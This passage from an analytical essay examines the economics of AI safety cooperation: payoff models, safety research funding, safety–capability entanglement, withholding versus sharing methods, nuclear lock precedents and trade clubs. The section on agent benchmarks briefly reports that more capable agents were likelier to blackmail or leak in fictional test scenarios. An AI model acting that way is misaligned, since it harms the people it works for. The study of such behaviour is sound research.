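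Safety practices vary widely. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave failing grades to xAI (US), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France), and the best overall grade to Anthropic. The institute campaigns for stronger AI safety measures, and its grades cover areas such as governance and transparency, so they can't be converted into a probability of disaster. A company with poor practices and a weaker model may also be less dangerous than a careful company with a stronger one.

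Even so, the grades support the weakest-link worry, and they complicate the arguments both for and against exclusion. A group meant for careful developers from one country or alliance would leave out some careless ones and might include others. Much safety research is already free to read, so lack of access is probably not the main reason that three companies failed, and they may need a stronger incentive to use what is available.

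### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would give competing companies such a reason. They wrote from OpenAI, so they knew the competition from the inside. In their model, two companies each choose whether to cooperate, by keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, or to defect, by letting it slip. A company receives *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it alone cooperates, *c* if it alone defects, and *d* if both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it does better to cooperate when

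*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five things make this more likely. The company may trust the other more, which raises *p*. It may also expect to gain more if both are careful (*a*), lose less by being careful alone (*b*), gain less by exploiting a careful competitor (*c*), or expect a worse result if both are careless (*d*).

Trust alone isn't enough to make companies cooperate. Suppose a company gets 4 if both cooperate (*a*), 0 if it cooperates alone (*b*), 5 if it defects alone (*c*) and 1 if both defect (*d*). If *p* is the probability that the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 4*p* and defecting 4*p* + 1, so a company does better to defect even when it is certain the other will cooperate. If customers learn to tell which company is safer, and this cuts the payoff from defecting alone from 5 to 3, defecting is worth 2*p* + 1 and cooperating is better whenever *p* is above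 one half. If a public grant also raises the payoff from cooperating alone from 0 to 0.5, the threshold falls to one third. After these changes, each company has a reason to show the other that it is being careful, because that evidence now gives the other a reason to be careful too.

This fits Askell and colleagues' account of why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Regulators, courts and customers make them bear more of the cost of failures. They also compare two schemes in which an industry regulates itself. Observers generally consider the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, more successful than Responsible Care, a programme of the US chemical industry. One likely reason is that the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose penalties. Two cases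 don't prove much, but they suggest that voluntary AI safety schemes will work better if a regulator backs them.

Askell and colleagues recommend four strategies that don't require companies to stop competing on products: correcting false beliefs about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening development to more oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. They admit that their model is crude, since companies can cooperate by degrees and may not know whether a competitor is keeping its word. They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. If latecomers do just as well, as they do in many markets, companies have less reason to cut corners on safety.

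For states, changing the payoffs often means compensating those that would lose by taking part. Grey and Segerie point to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, which gave developing countries money and technology. The treaty also benefited from a clear scientific consensus and from substitutes for the banned chemicals. AI has neither to the same degree, and it changes much faster. Trust between states is also fragile. A 2023 US executive order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, but the next president rescinded it, so a foreign government that had relaxed its own precautions because of the order would have made a mistake.

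### Who pays for safety research

Spending on AI safety research has grown very quickly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of the main philanthropic funders, lists entries totaling roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals are rough because some grants appear twice, when one funder gives through another, and several of the 2026 entries are guesses, such as one that doubles a half-year figure. The estimates also define AI safety differently, but no plausible correction for these problems would remove an increase this large.

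More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training for the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The next funders in the bulletin are Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, with an expected $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, with $250 million.

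Philanthropic funding for AI safety resembles Olson's privileged group, in which one member cares enough about the result to pay for it whatever others do, and everyone else benefits. The difference is that the donors' motive is altruism. The funding lasts only as long as the donor has the money and stays interested. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of money depends on AI companies going public. The budget for checking these companies would then depend on their share price, and some of the people funding criticism of the industry would owe their wealth to it.

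Governments have paid for some research jointly. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched a fund of over £15 million for research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners later brought the total to £27 million and that the first round supports 60 projects. One contributor, the developer OpenAI, gave $7.5 million. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* said that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe and beneficial for everyone. The gift shows that a developer will sometimes pay for research that its competitors can use, although the sum is very small for a company of OpenAI's size.

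Nobody outside the AI developers knows how much they spend on safety. The columnist Parmy Olson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, made a rough estimate from staffing and concluded that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside the money for making models more powerful. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort the titles of 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The share about safety had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at DeepMind and fallen steadily at Anthropic. The author warned that publication counts are a poor measure of effort, and that Anthropic's share may have fallen only because its product teams started to publish more. The counts also omit work that companies keep secret, so they are weak evidence of how much safety work companies do.

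Safety research is undersupplied, in the economist's sense, if another dollar spent on it would bring the world more than a dollar of benefit. The small share of spending in these figures doesn't show this, since a country may spend far less on inspecting bridges than on building them and still inspect them enough. The best direct evidence comes from what funders turn down. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. This suggests that worthwhile projects still go without money, although a funder that wants others to contribute has some reason to describe the field this way.

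Coefficient Giving also reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own main constraint is staff time. If so, extra money will do less good in the short run than the size of the gap suggests, because some of it will raise salaries and move researchers between employers. Higher pay does eventually attract newcomers, though, and money can buy computing power at once. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new alignment laboratory led by Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant consists of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

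Safety research is probably still undersupplied, but the case for this rests more on the incentives to free-ride and the unfunded proposals than on the funding totals. That funding also goes mostly to discoveries and total effort. It does little to make a careless developer adopt a method that already exists, and the problem of the fourth developer could remain however large the research budget became.

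### Whether a duty to share would reduce investment

Blomquist and colleagues don't estimate how much a duty to share would reduce companies' investment in safety, but a hypothetical example shows how it could. Suppose a safety method costs 10 to develop and would earn its developer 14 if competitors couldn't use it, because customers would prefer the safer product. If the developer had to share the method at once, it would earn only 8. It would then lose 2 by developing the method, so it wouldn't develop it and would have nothing to share.

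The case for secrecy is good here, but several cheaper remedies would also work. A public grant of 3 would make the method worth developing even with immediate sharing. Delaying sharing by a year might also be enough, if the head start raised the developer's earnings from 8 to 11. Or four developers could split the cost equally. If the method is worth 8 to each when all of them have it, each gains 5.5, which is more than the 4 that one of them would gain by keeping it secret. They would still need a binding agreement, because each would prefer to let the other three pay.

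Lower private spending doesn't always reduce safety. Four companies that keep their work secret may each spend 10 units on finding the same method. If the first company to find the method shares it, the other three can save their money or spend it on another problem. Total spending on the method then falls from 40 units to 10 without making anyone less safe.

AI developers already invest heavily in work that others copy. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI spends about ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Companies further from the frontier should be able to learn what works from the leaders and skip many costly experiments. OpenAI keeps spending anyway, presumably because a few months' lead is worth a lot. This incentive is weaker for safety, which wins fewer customers than new abilities do. Somebody else has to fund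 the safeguards that customers don't pay for, whether or not developers have a duty to share them.

A duty to publish every dangerous flaw a developer finds in its models penalises those that look, so some may prefer not to search. Requiring all developers to carry out certain tests would remove that option. A levy on all developers to fund shared research would make free-riders contribute too, but it would have to cover several countries, or developers could move to escape it.

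### A joint international project

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, proposes joint funding on a larger scale. Its AI Safety Project would be modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France. It would hire leading researchers and give them computing power, engineers and access to advanced models through agreements with developers. The paper notes that AI safety may be underfunded by default because it is a public good, and that the Project would let countries and companies contribute together.

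Such a project suits best-shot goods, for which scale matters. The Alignment Project pools money but divides it among 60 separate teams. Resolution has a single team with its own computing power but depends on one donor. The proposal by Ho and colleagues would combine shared funding with a large laboratory. It would also give governments a stake in the results, which might make them more willing to write those results into rules.

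Ho and colleagues raise two objections to the Project themselves. One is that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models, where they can study the systems directly and influence decisions. The shortage of skilled people in 2026 makes this objection more serious than it was in 2023. They suggest that company researchers could hold joint appointments, which would help, though these researchers would have to split their time between two jobs. Training new researchers would address the objection better than mainly recruiting established ones.

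The other objection is that developers may refuse to give outside researchers access to their models, because the researchers might copy a model's weights, imitate the model from its answers or learn how to build a similar one. But people can red-team a model through an online service without holding the weights. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, does need the weights, but it can often use older and less sensitive models. Dangers that appear only in the newest models would then be studied only by the companies that own them.

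Ho and colleagues would also consider restricting the Project's membership, although they want it to become broad in the long run so that developers around the world accept and use its research. These aims conflict less than they seem to, because the proposal would publish safety-relevant insights for the whole world and let member states own the commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. A country that stayed out and paid nothing could still read how to make its models safer. It would be free-riding, but members would have good reason to want this if its developers were careless.

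## Withholding safety research because it also advances capability

An international project that publishes its safety findings also hands them to developers who may use them to build stronger models. This is the main argument for keeping safety research secret that doesn't depend on profit or free-riding. It has four premises:

1. Some safety work makes AI systems more capable.
2. A rival would use the added capability dangerously.
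3. Withholding the work keeps that capability from the rival.
4. The danger this avoids is greater than the safety it gives up.

The argument needs all four to hold, and each may hold for one method or rival but not another. Some safety work also makes AI systems more capable, or requires capable systems, a problem called safety–capability entanglement. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. RLHF helps models do what people intend, but it also turned language models into much more useful products. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a safety technique with "capability externalities", or side effects on performance.

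### How closely safety scores follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured entanglement across the benchmarks then in use. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score per model. This score was the first principal component, the weighted combination of the 12 results that varied most between models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in those results.

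They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

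| Property tested | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not just agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
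| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP, cybersecurity part | −86.0% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Sometimes the result depended on how researchers measured a property. For example, one common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while another had a correlation of only 20.1%. The main concern in the paper was "safetywashing", in which a company presents an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

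These correlations are weaker evidence for the first premise than they may seem. They show that more capable models tend to score higher on ETHICS, but not that work on machine ethics makes models more capable. To test that, researchers would have to train the same model with and without a safety method and compare the capabilities of the two versions. A developer that withholds a method because of entanglement should have run this test, or at least have good reason to expect that it would show a gain in capability.

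The correlations are more useful for deciding which safety work rivals most need. If a property improves with capability, a rival's models will probably acquire it anyway as they get stronger. Resistance to jailbreaks didn't improve with capability, and flattery got worse. A rival that builds stronger models without help on these problems may therefore build more dangerous ones, which is a reason to share research on them.

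Later studies also found that entanglement varies by topic. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other tests of the same property. On privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models tended to do worse. The findings held for models released both before and after October 2024. Entanglement can arise from a test's design. In one bias test, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, so a model may fail because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

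The evidence on AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, is less settled. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared general knowledge with behaviour in up to 22 models. On a scale from −1 to 1, knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at simulated retail tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 with about 40 models, so the apparent harm from capability may partly reflect which models they chose. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several other benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more.

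The first premise is therefore true of some safety work, including RLHF, but nobody has shown that it is true of most. It is least plausible for methods that only restrict a model, such as a classifier that blocks questions about weapons.

### What a rival gains, and for how long

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two ways shared safety work could raise capability. It could advance the most capable models everywhere, or it could help a rival catch up with the leader. If a method makes every model that uses it more dangerous, the developer that discovered it also adds to the danger by using it. Bucknall and colleagues note that this could be a reason not to do the research, even alone.

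A developer that uses a safety method but withholds it from a rival must believe that its own use is safer than the rival's. This is sometimes true, since developers differ widely in how careful they are, but every developer would like to believe it about itself. The case for withholding is most convincing when the rival has a known harmful purpose, such as an army's plan to use AI for cyberattacks, and much less convincing when the rival is a company that would use the method to sell a better chatbot.

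Even a dangerous rival may get the method without help. Telling a language model to "think step by step" improves its performance on many tasks. Evaluators use such instructions to find out the most a model can do, and some developers now build this instruction into their reasoning models. It is both a testing technique and a way to raise capability, but keeping it secret would have been hopeless because any user could discover it by typing a few words.

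A complicated training method is easier to keep secret, but secrecy tends to weaken over time, and research communities overlap. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do, including on AI safety, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

In most cases, withholding a method only delays a rival's discovery of it. If the rival would find the method within six months, secrecy prevents at most six months of dangerous use, and the rival's systems lack the method's protection for the same period. A developer that uses the time to prepare a defence gains more from the delay than one that waits.

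### When sharing reduces expected failures

The last premise requires comparing how much a method improves safety with how much it improves capability. For example, a rival might run one AI system with a 10% chance of a serious failure over some period. A shared method would cut this chance to 4%, but it would also make the system more useful, so the rival would run three of them. Sharing the method would then raise the expected number of failures from 0.10 (1 × 0.10) to 0.12 (3 × 0.04), even though each system would be much safer.

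In general, let the rival run *n* systems without sharing, each with a chance *p* of failing, and *N* systems with sharing, each with a chance *P*. Sharing lowers the expected number of failures when

*NP* < *np*, or equivalently *N*/*n* < *p*/*P*.

Sharing helps if it increases the number of systems by a smaller factor than it reduces the risk of each. In the example, the method reduces the risk by a factor of 2.5. If the rival ran two systems instead of three, sharing would reduce the expected failures to 0.08.

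*N*/*n* should include only the growth that the method causes. Suppose the rival was going to run three systems anyway, because it had already bought the chips and found the customers. Then withholding the method leaves 0.30 expected failures and sharing it leaves 0.12. The argument for secrecy depends on how much of the rival's expansion requires the method. If the rival is growing fast without it, that may be a reason to share.

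The condition becomes stricter if the method makes failures worse or leaves some dangers unchanged. If sharing doubled the number of systems but each failure did 50% more damage, the expected damage would again rise from 0.10 to 0.12, measured in failures of the original size. If each system also had a 2% chance of helping a criminal cause a disaster, and the method did not reduce that chance, the total risk per system would fall only from 12% to 6%. Sharing would then help only if the number of systems less than doubled.

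In the earlier example of four developers, sharing a safety method with the least careful one greatly reduced the overall risk. That example assumed the method wouldn't change how many systems that developer ran or how powerful they were, which is reasonable for a classifier that blocks weapons queries but not for RLHF.

Nobody has good figures to put into the condition. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the danger that people will permanently lose control of AI, and assumes that safety knowledge gained now will also protect later, stronger models. Its central unknown is how much protection a month of research provides. Nobody has measured this, which counts against confident claims on either side. The assumption that knowledge carries over does suggest, however, that withholding research would leave the rival's later models less protected as well as its present ones,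 because they too would lack whatever it might have learned.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models an outsider who makes computing power cheaper for one of several competing developers. Helping a developer that is much more careful than its competitors often improves safety, but helping one that is only somewhat more careful can often reduce it. The effect depends on whether extra computing power increases safety or performance faster. The model isn't about sharing knowledge, but sharing a method that raises performance may have similar effects. A developer's good reputation is therefore not enough to show that giving it such a method would reduce risk.

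### Topics that rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues ask which topics carry the least risk, a question that doesn't require precise figures. Besides the two dangers from capability, they consider whether cooperation would reveal secrets about other strategic technology, and whether it would give a partner a chance to do harm. For example, a study of how AI could attack a country's power grid might require that country to describe the grid to its rival. A partner might also plant a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, in software that both sides use.

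They applied these criteria to four areas.

| Area | Why the risk may be low | When the risk is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as checking how much computing power a developer used | It confirms claims about a system without improving the system | Inspectors see secret hardware, or a backdoor lets a partner fake compliance |
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | They record what all sides already know | The protocol covers national security in detail, or a state bends it to favour its own companies |
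| Infrastructure, such as testing software or a shared computing centre | Much similar infrastructure already exists | A partner uses it to build stronger or harmful systems |
| Evaluations, such as tests for false or biased answers | They measure a system without improving it | The test draws out dangerous abilities or needs secret knowledge of weapons |

They judge verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't recommend avoiding the last two. Differences within an area can matter more than those between areas. A test for biased answers reveals little, whereas a method for drawing out a model's full ability to attack computers might help someone use that ability. They also think rivals could evaluate the monitoring systems around a model with less risk than evaluating the model itself. They suggest guarding against backdoors by developing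 verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

These are the authors' judgements rather than measurements, and they don't include an estimate of the benefits. A topic may be safe to share partly because it contains little that is new. A protocol that records what everyone knows won't make a model more capable, but it will reduce risk only if it changes what developers do. But because it is unlikely to increase the number of systems, it only needs to reduce risk a little to meet the sharing condition.

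*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a similar distinction within evaluation. It describes some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an "area of mutual interest", but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. The 2026 edition says more broadly that research on managing AI's risks is often of mutual interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. It applies this particularly to the safety of open-weight models, because their risks cross borders and people can remove most safeguards fairly easily.

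The two editions aren't independent support for Bucknall and colleagues' paper, because Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both the paper and the 2026 edition, which cites it. But staff of Alibaba, Huawei, OpenAI and Anthropic also contributed to the 2026 edition. Researchers from competing companies and countries can evidently agree on a list of shareable topics, even if they don't decide what their employers release.

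### How the United States shared nuclear safety technology

The United States faced a similar choice over whether to help other nuclear powers secure their weapons. In the early 1960s it began to fit some of its own with permissive action links (PALs), locks that stop anyone from detonating a weapon without the right code. A lock on a Soviet weapon would protect Americans too, since a rogue Soviet officer might otherwise start a war. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with other nuclear powers and when it refused.

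The United States shared basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on Ding, say this happened because both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Soviet engineers could build their own version from the idea.

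In the 1990s the United States declined to share PALs with China because the locks had become a much more intricate part of the weapon, and explaining them could have revealed how American warheads worked. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to protect its arsenal, but not the locks. Pakistan had its own reason for caution, because a foreign lock might contain a hidden switch that let the Americans disable the weapon. Bucknall and colleagues raise the same fear about backdoors in jointly developed AI tools.

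Russia received more help. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons scientists worked together for years to secure Russia's nuclear material. Ding attributes the different outcomes largely to the complexity of the technology. A simple device can be copied from a description, but sharing a complex one requires long contact between specialists, which governments allow only when there is enough trust. The American and Russian laboratories had time to build that trust.

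China and the United States did cooperate on less sensitive matters. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that after relations opened in the early 1970s the two countries worked together on nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security. He describes China as a latecomer that was eager to learn. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear threats, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject, and the experts who met at the centre in July 2026 did so unofficially. Cooperation can break down for political reasons even on a topic that both sides once considered safe to work on together.

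The nuclear precedent supports sharing AI safety methods that can be explained without revealing how to build a powerful model. A finding that a certain kind of monitor often fails can be shared this way, as could the early permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A method that is inseparable from how a company trains its best model is more like the later PALs, which were harder to explain without revealing the weapon's design.

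The comparison is weakest on capability. RLHF made language models much more useful, whereas a PAL doesn't make a bomb more destructive, so the United States didn't have to fear that the lock itself would improve Soviet warheads. A lock could still have an indirect effect, because a government that worries less about accidents may keep more weapons ready to fire, which would be like running three AI systems instead of one.

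Engineers could check whether a permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on a nuclear warhead, blocked the firing signal. Nobody can yet be sure that an AI safety method will work on next year's models, so the benefit of sharing it is less certain. Governments also controlled the warheads, whereas most advanced AI is developed by companies, which have customers, investors and staff who may leave. This makes it harder to keep a method secret, but also harder to share it with only one rival.

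### Sharing part of a method

A developer can publish the principle of a method and keep the details secret, much as the United States did with the early locks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure that separate the evidence for a safety claim from information that would increase capability. At one level, a developer would publish its material without sensitive prompts, model weights or details of attacks. The paper compares this to drug companies publishing trial plans and data on side effects but not manufacturing methods.

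This works well for letting outsiders judge a claim. It works less well for making a careless rival safer, because the rival has to build the safeguard to benefit from it, whereas patients can benefit from a drug without manufacturing it. How much the principle helps depends on the rival's skill. Soviet engineers could build a lock from a basic design, but a small AI company may not be able to build a reliable monitor from a summary.

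A trusted intermediary can share the benefits of research without sharing its details. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes could share with institutes in other countries. Sharing detailed evaluation methods would let more institutes test models, but a leak could help criminals draw out the abilities that the tests look for. Sharing preliminary research results is a "gray area" because it can prevent duplicated work and build trust but might also leak capability research.

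An institute could reduce the danger by running the test itself. The rival would submit its model and learn whether it failed, without seeing the questions or the techniques. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations of secure testing environments that keep test data private. The rival would still have to trust the institute with its model, and a Chinese developer might not trust an American institute. An institute in a third country, or one that both governments ran, would have a better chance of being trusted. Either would also be an obvious target for spies, since it would hold both sides' secrets.

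Developers can also release a model with one dangerous ability reduced. The Chinese developer Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the gain over it by about a sixth.

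Filtering the training data was a sensible safeguard for an open-weight model. Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). After that, it couldn't monitor users or close their accounts. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes careful filtering of training data as the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Someone with enough data and computing power could still train the missing knowledge back in.

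The score probably fell only modestly because the knowledge useful for attacks is entangled with general programming knowledge. An attacker needs to understand how software works, and a model can learn that from ordinary programming material. Ren and colleagues likewise found that more capable models almost always knew more that would help in a cyberattack. Removing much more of this knowledge might have made the model worse at programming and less useful to people who repair software flaws. The same conflict affects the restricted cyber models of 2026.

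Filtering made the release safer than publishing the same model unfiltered, but it may not have made publication safer than keeping an unfiltered model behind a monitored service. If harm were proportional to the hacking score, the filter would make each attacker about 10% less harmful, so publication would increase total harm if it raised the number of attackers by more than about 12%. Harm may not be proportional to the score, and an attacker who fails once can try again. But free downloads and the loss of monitoring could easily attract that many more attackers, so a filter this weak can't by itself justify publishing the weights.

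## Clubs that reward members and shut out non-members

Withholding something valuable can also make outsiders more careful. A group of countries might sell its best AI models only to countries that enforce a common safety standard, and open its market to any country that starts to comply. This conditional exclusion is meant to reduce free-riding. The group can't stop outsiders from benefiting from a lower worldwide risk of catastrophe, so it ties membership to a benefit it can withhold.

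### When a state would join

Suppose complying with a club's safety rules would cost a state 10, in inspections, slower releases and lost sales, while the lower risk would be worth 4 to it. Other countries would benefit too, but a state that considers only its own interests loses 6 by complying, so it doesn't. The club then gives access to its market or its models, worth 8 to the state, only to states that comply. Joining now brings the state 12 in benefits at a cost of 10, so it joins.

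If the state can get a similar model elsewhere, access to the club's models may be worth only 5. Joining then brings 9 for a cost of 10, and the state stays out at −1. In general, a state joins when

*b* + *a* > *c*,

where *b* is the safety benefit to the state itself, *a* is what exclusion would cost it and *c* is the cost of complying.

The threat of exclusion has less effect if the state doubts it. If the state thinks the club would really exclude it with probability *q*, access adds only 8*q* to the value of joining, so the state joins only if *q* is above 75%. A club that has a large market but often makes exceptions may therefore attract only countries that wanted to comply anyway.

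A club can make up for a weak threat of exclusion by helping with the costs of joining. If it paid 3 of the 10 in costs, the state with a substitute would gain 2 by joining. Exclusion that fails does some harm, because members lose sales and the outsider turns to suppliers that may not ask about safety.

The effect of exclusion also depends on what the club withholds. Keeping a safety method from a careless state leaves that state's AI more dangerous to everyone, as in the earlier example of the four developers. Access to chips, models and customers is better leverage, because losing it costs the outsider money or slows its AI development without removing a safeguard.

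### Nordhaus's climate club

The best-known model of such a club is about carbon emissions. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) starts with how countries behave when each acts only in its own interest. In a simple version, a country sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output times the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Ten countries of equal size would each set a price at 10% of the efficient level. With countries' actual sizes, the average is about 12%.

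Voluntary agreements do little better in the model. If countries are identical, only groups of two or three are stable, so ten countries would form five pairs and set a price one-fifth of the efficient one. As a group grows, its agreed price rises further above what each member would choose alone, so members are more tempted to leave.

Nordhaus's club therefore adds a penalty. Members keep their carbon price at or above an agreed target, using a tax or tradable permits, and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. He simulated 15 regions with four target prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%. The table gives annual gains or losses, in 2011 dollars, for his example of the United States deciding whether to join a club of the other high-income countries with a target of $25 a tonne.

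| Tariff on non-members | US joins | US stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion | $7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4% | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | $44.1 billion |

Much of the change comes from the $36.7 billion that the United States would gain by putting tariffs on the countries still outside. But it would join even without that gain, because staying out would cost it $15.6 billion in trade.

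No region joined without a tariff. At a target carbon price of $25, a 3% tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50, a 5% tariff captured nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. With medium tariffs, the $100 target led to a lower average carbon price than the $50 target did, because most regions preferred to pay the penalty. An AI club could likewise set a standard so demanding that it produces less safety than a moderate one would.

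The penalties also fell unevenly. In the simulations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88% of cases, China in 63%, India in 53% and South Africa in 45%. South Africa often lost out because its economy depends heavily on carbon, so both joining and staying out were expensive. A country may similarly stay out of an AI club because it can't afford inspectors, even if its developers are as careful as other countries' developers.

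Nordhaus described the club as an idealised blueprint and assumed that non-members wouldn't retaliate. Retaliation would reduce what members gain from their tariffs. The model is good evidence that a modest penalty can change a country's decision, but its tariff rates can't be applied to AI, for which nobody has comparable estimates of costs and damages.

### Trade bans in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals put conditional exclusion into practice through trade rules, set out in *Article 4* (UN Environment Programme). Parties to the treaty had to ban trade in the main controlled chemicals with non-parties, starting with imports in January 1990 and adding exports in January 1993. The rules later extended to more chemicals and to products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Parties also had to stop subsidising exports of equipment that would help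 non-parties make the chemicals.

Two exceptions made this very different from an embargo. A country that hadn't joined could keep trading if the parties found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits and had submitted the data to prove it. UNEP's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists a decision applying this exception to Colombia. Under the second exception, the limits on equipment and subsidies didn't cover anything that helped a country recycle or destroy the chemicals, develop alternatives or otherwise cut emissions. An AI club could similarly restrict exports of powerful models while leaving safety methods open to everyone.

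The penalty also applied to each new set of controls. When the parties added a chemical, even a country that had already joined counted as a non-party for that chemical until it accepted the new limits.

All members of the United Nations eventually joined, but the bans were only part of the reason, since aid and substitute chemicals also made joining easier. Negotiators later disagreed about whether the trade measures mattered more for attracting members or for preventing production from moving to non-members.

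Several conditions made the bans practical. A small number of countries made most of the chemicals, so a non-party without its own factories had few other suppliers. Customs officers could identify a drum of refrigerant. Members also gave up little in the long run by refusing to trade in chemicals that they were going to phase out anyway.

AI meets these conditions only in part. Few companies make the most advanced chips, but customers can use AI models over the internet without anything passing through customs, and members of an AI club would want to keep selling AI. Substitutes for the club's AI models also make it cheaper to stay out, whereas a substitute for an ozone-depleting chemical made it cheaper to comply with the treaty.

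### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) applies conditional exclusion to AI in detail. It proposes an International AI Organization that would agree minimum safety standards with national regulators and then certify countries. To be certified, a country would have to put the standards into its law and be able to enforce them. Certified countries could refuse to export chips and models to uncertified countries, and could refuse to import products whose supply chains involved AI from those countries.

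Under the proposal, an international organization would certify countries rather than companies, because international inspectors might carry away a company's secrets. Each government would inspect its own developers, and the organization would check whether the government was doing its job. Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards and audits countries, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar the airlines of a country that doesn't meet them.

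One version of the standards would require countries to license three things:

- **Models** trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations. The developer would tell its regulator about the data, training and hardware in advance, and have the risks evaluated.
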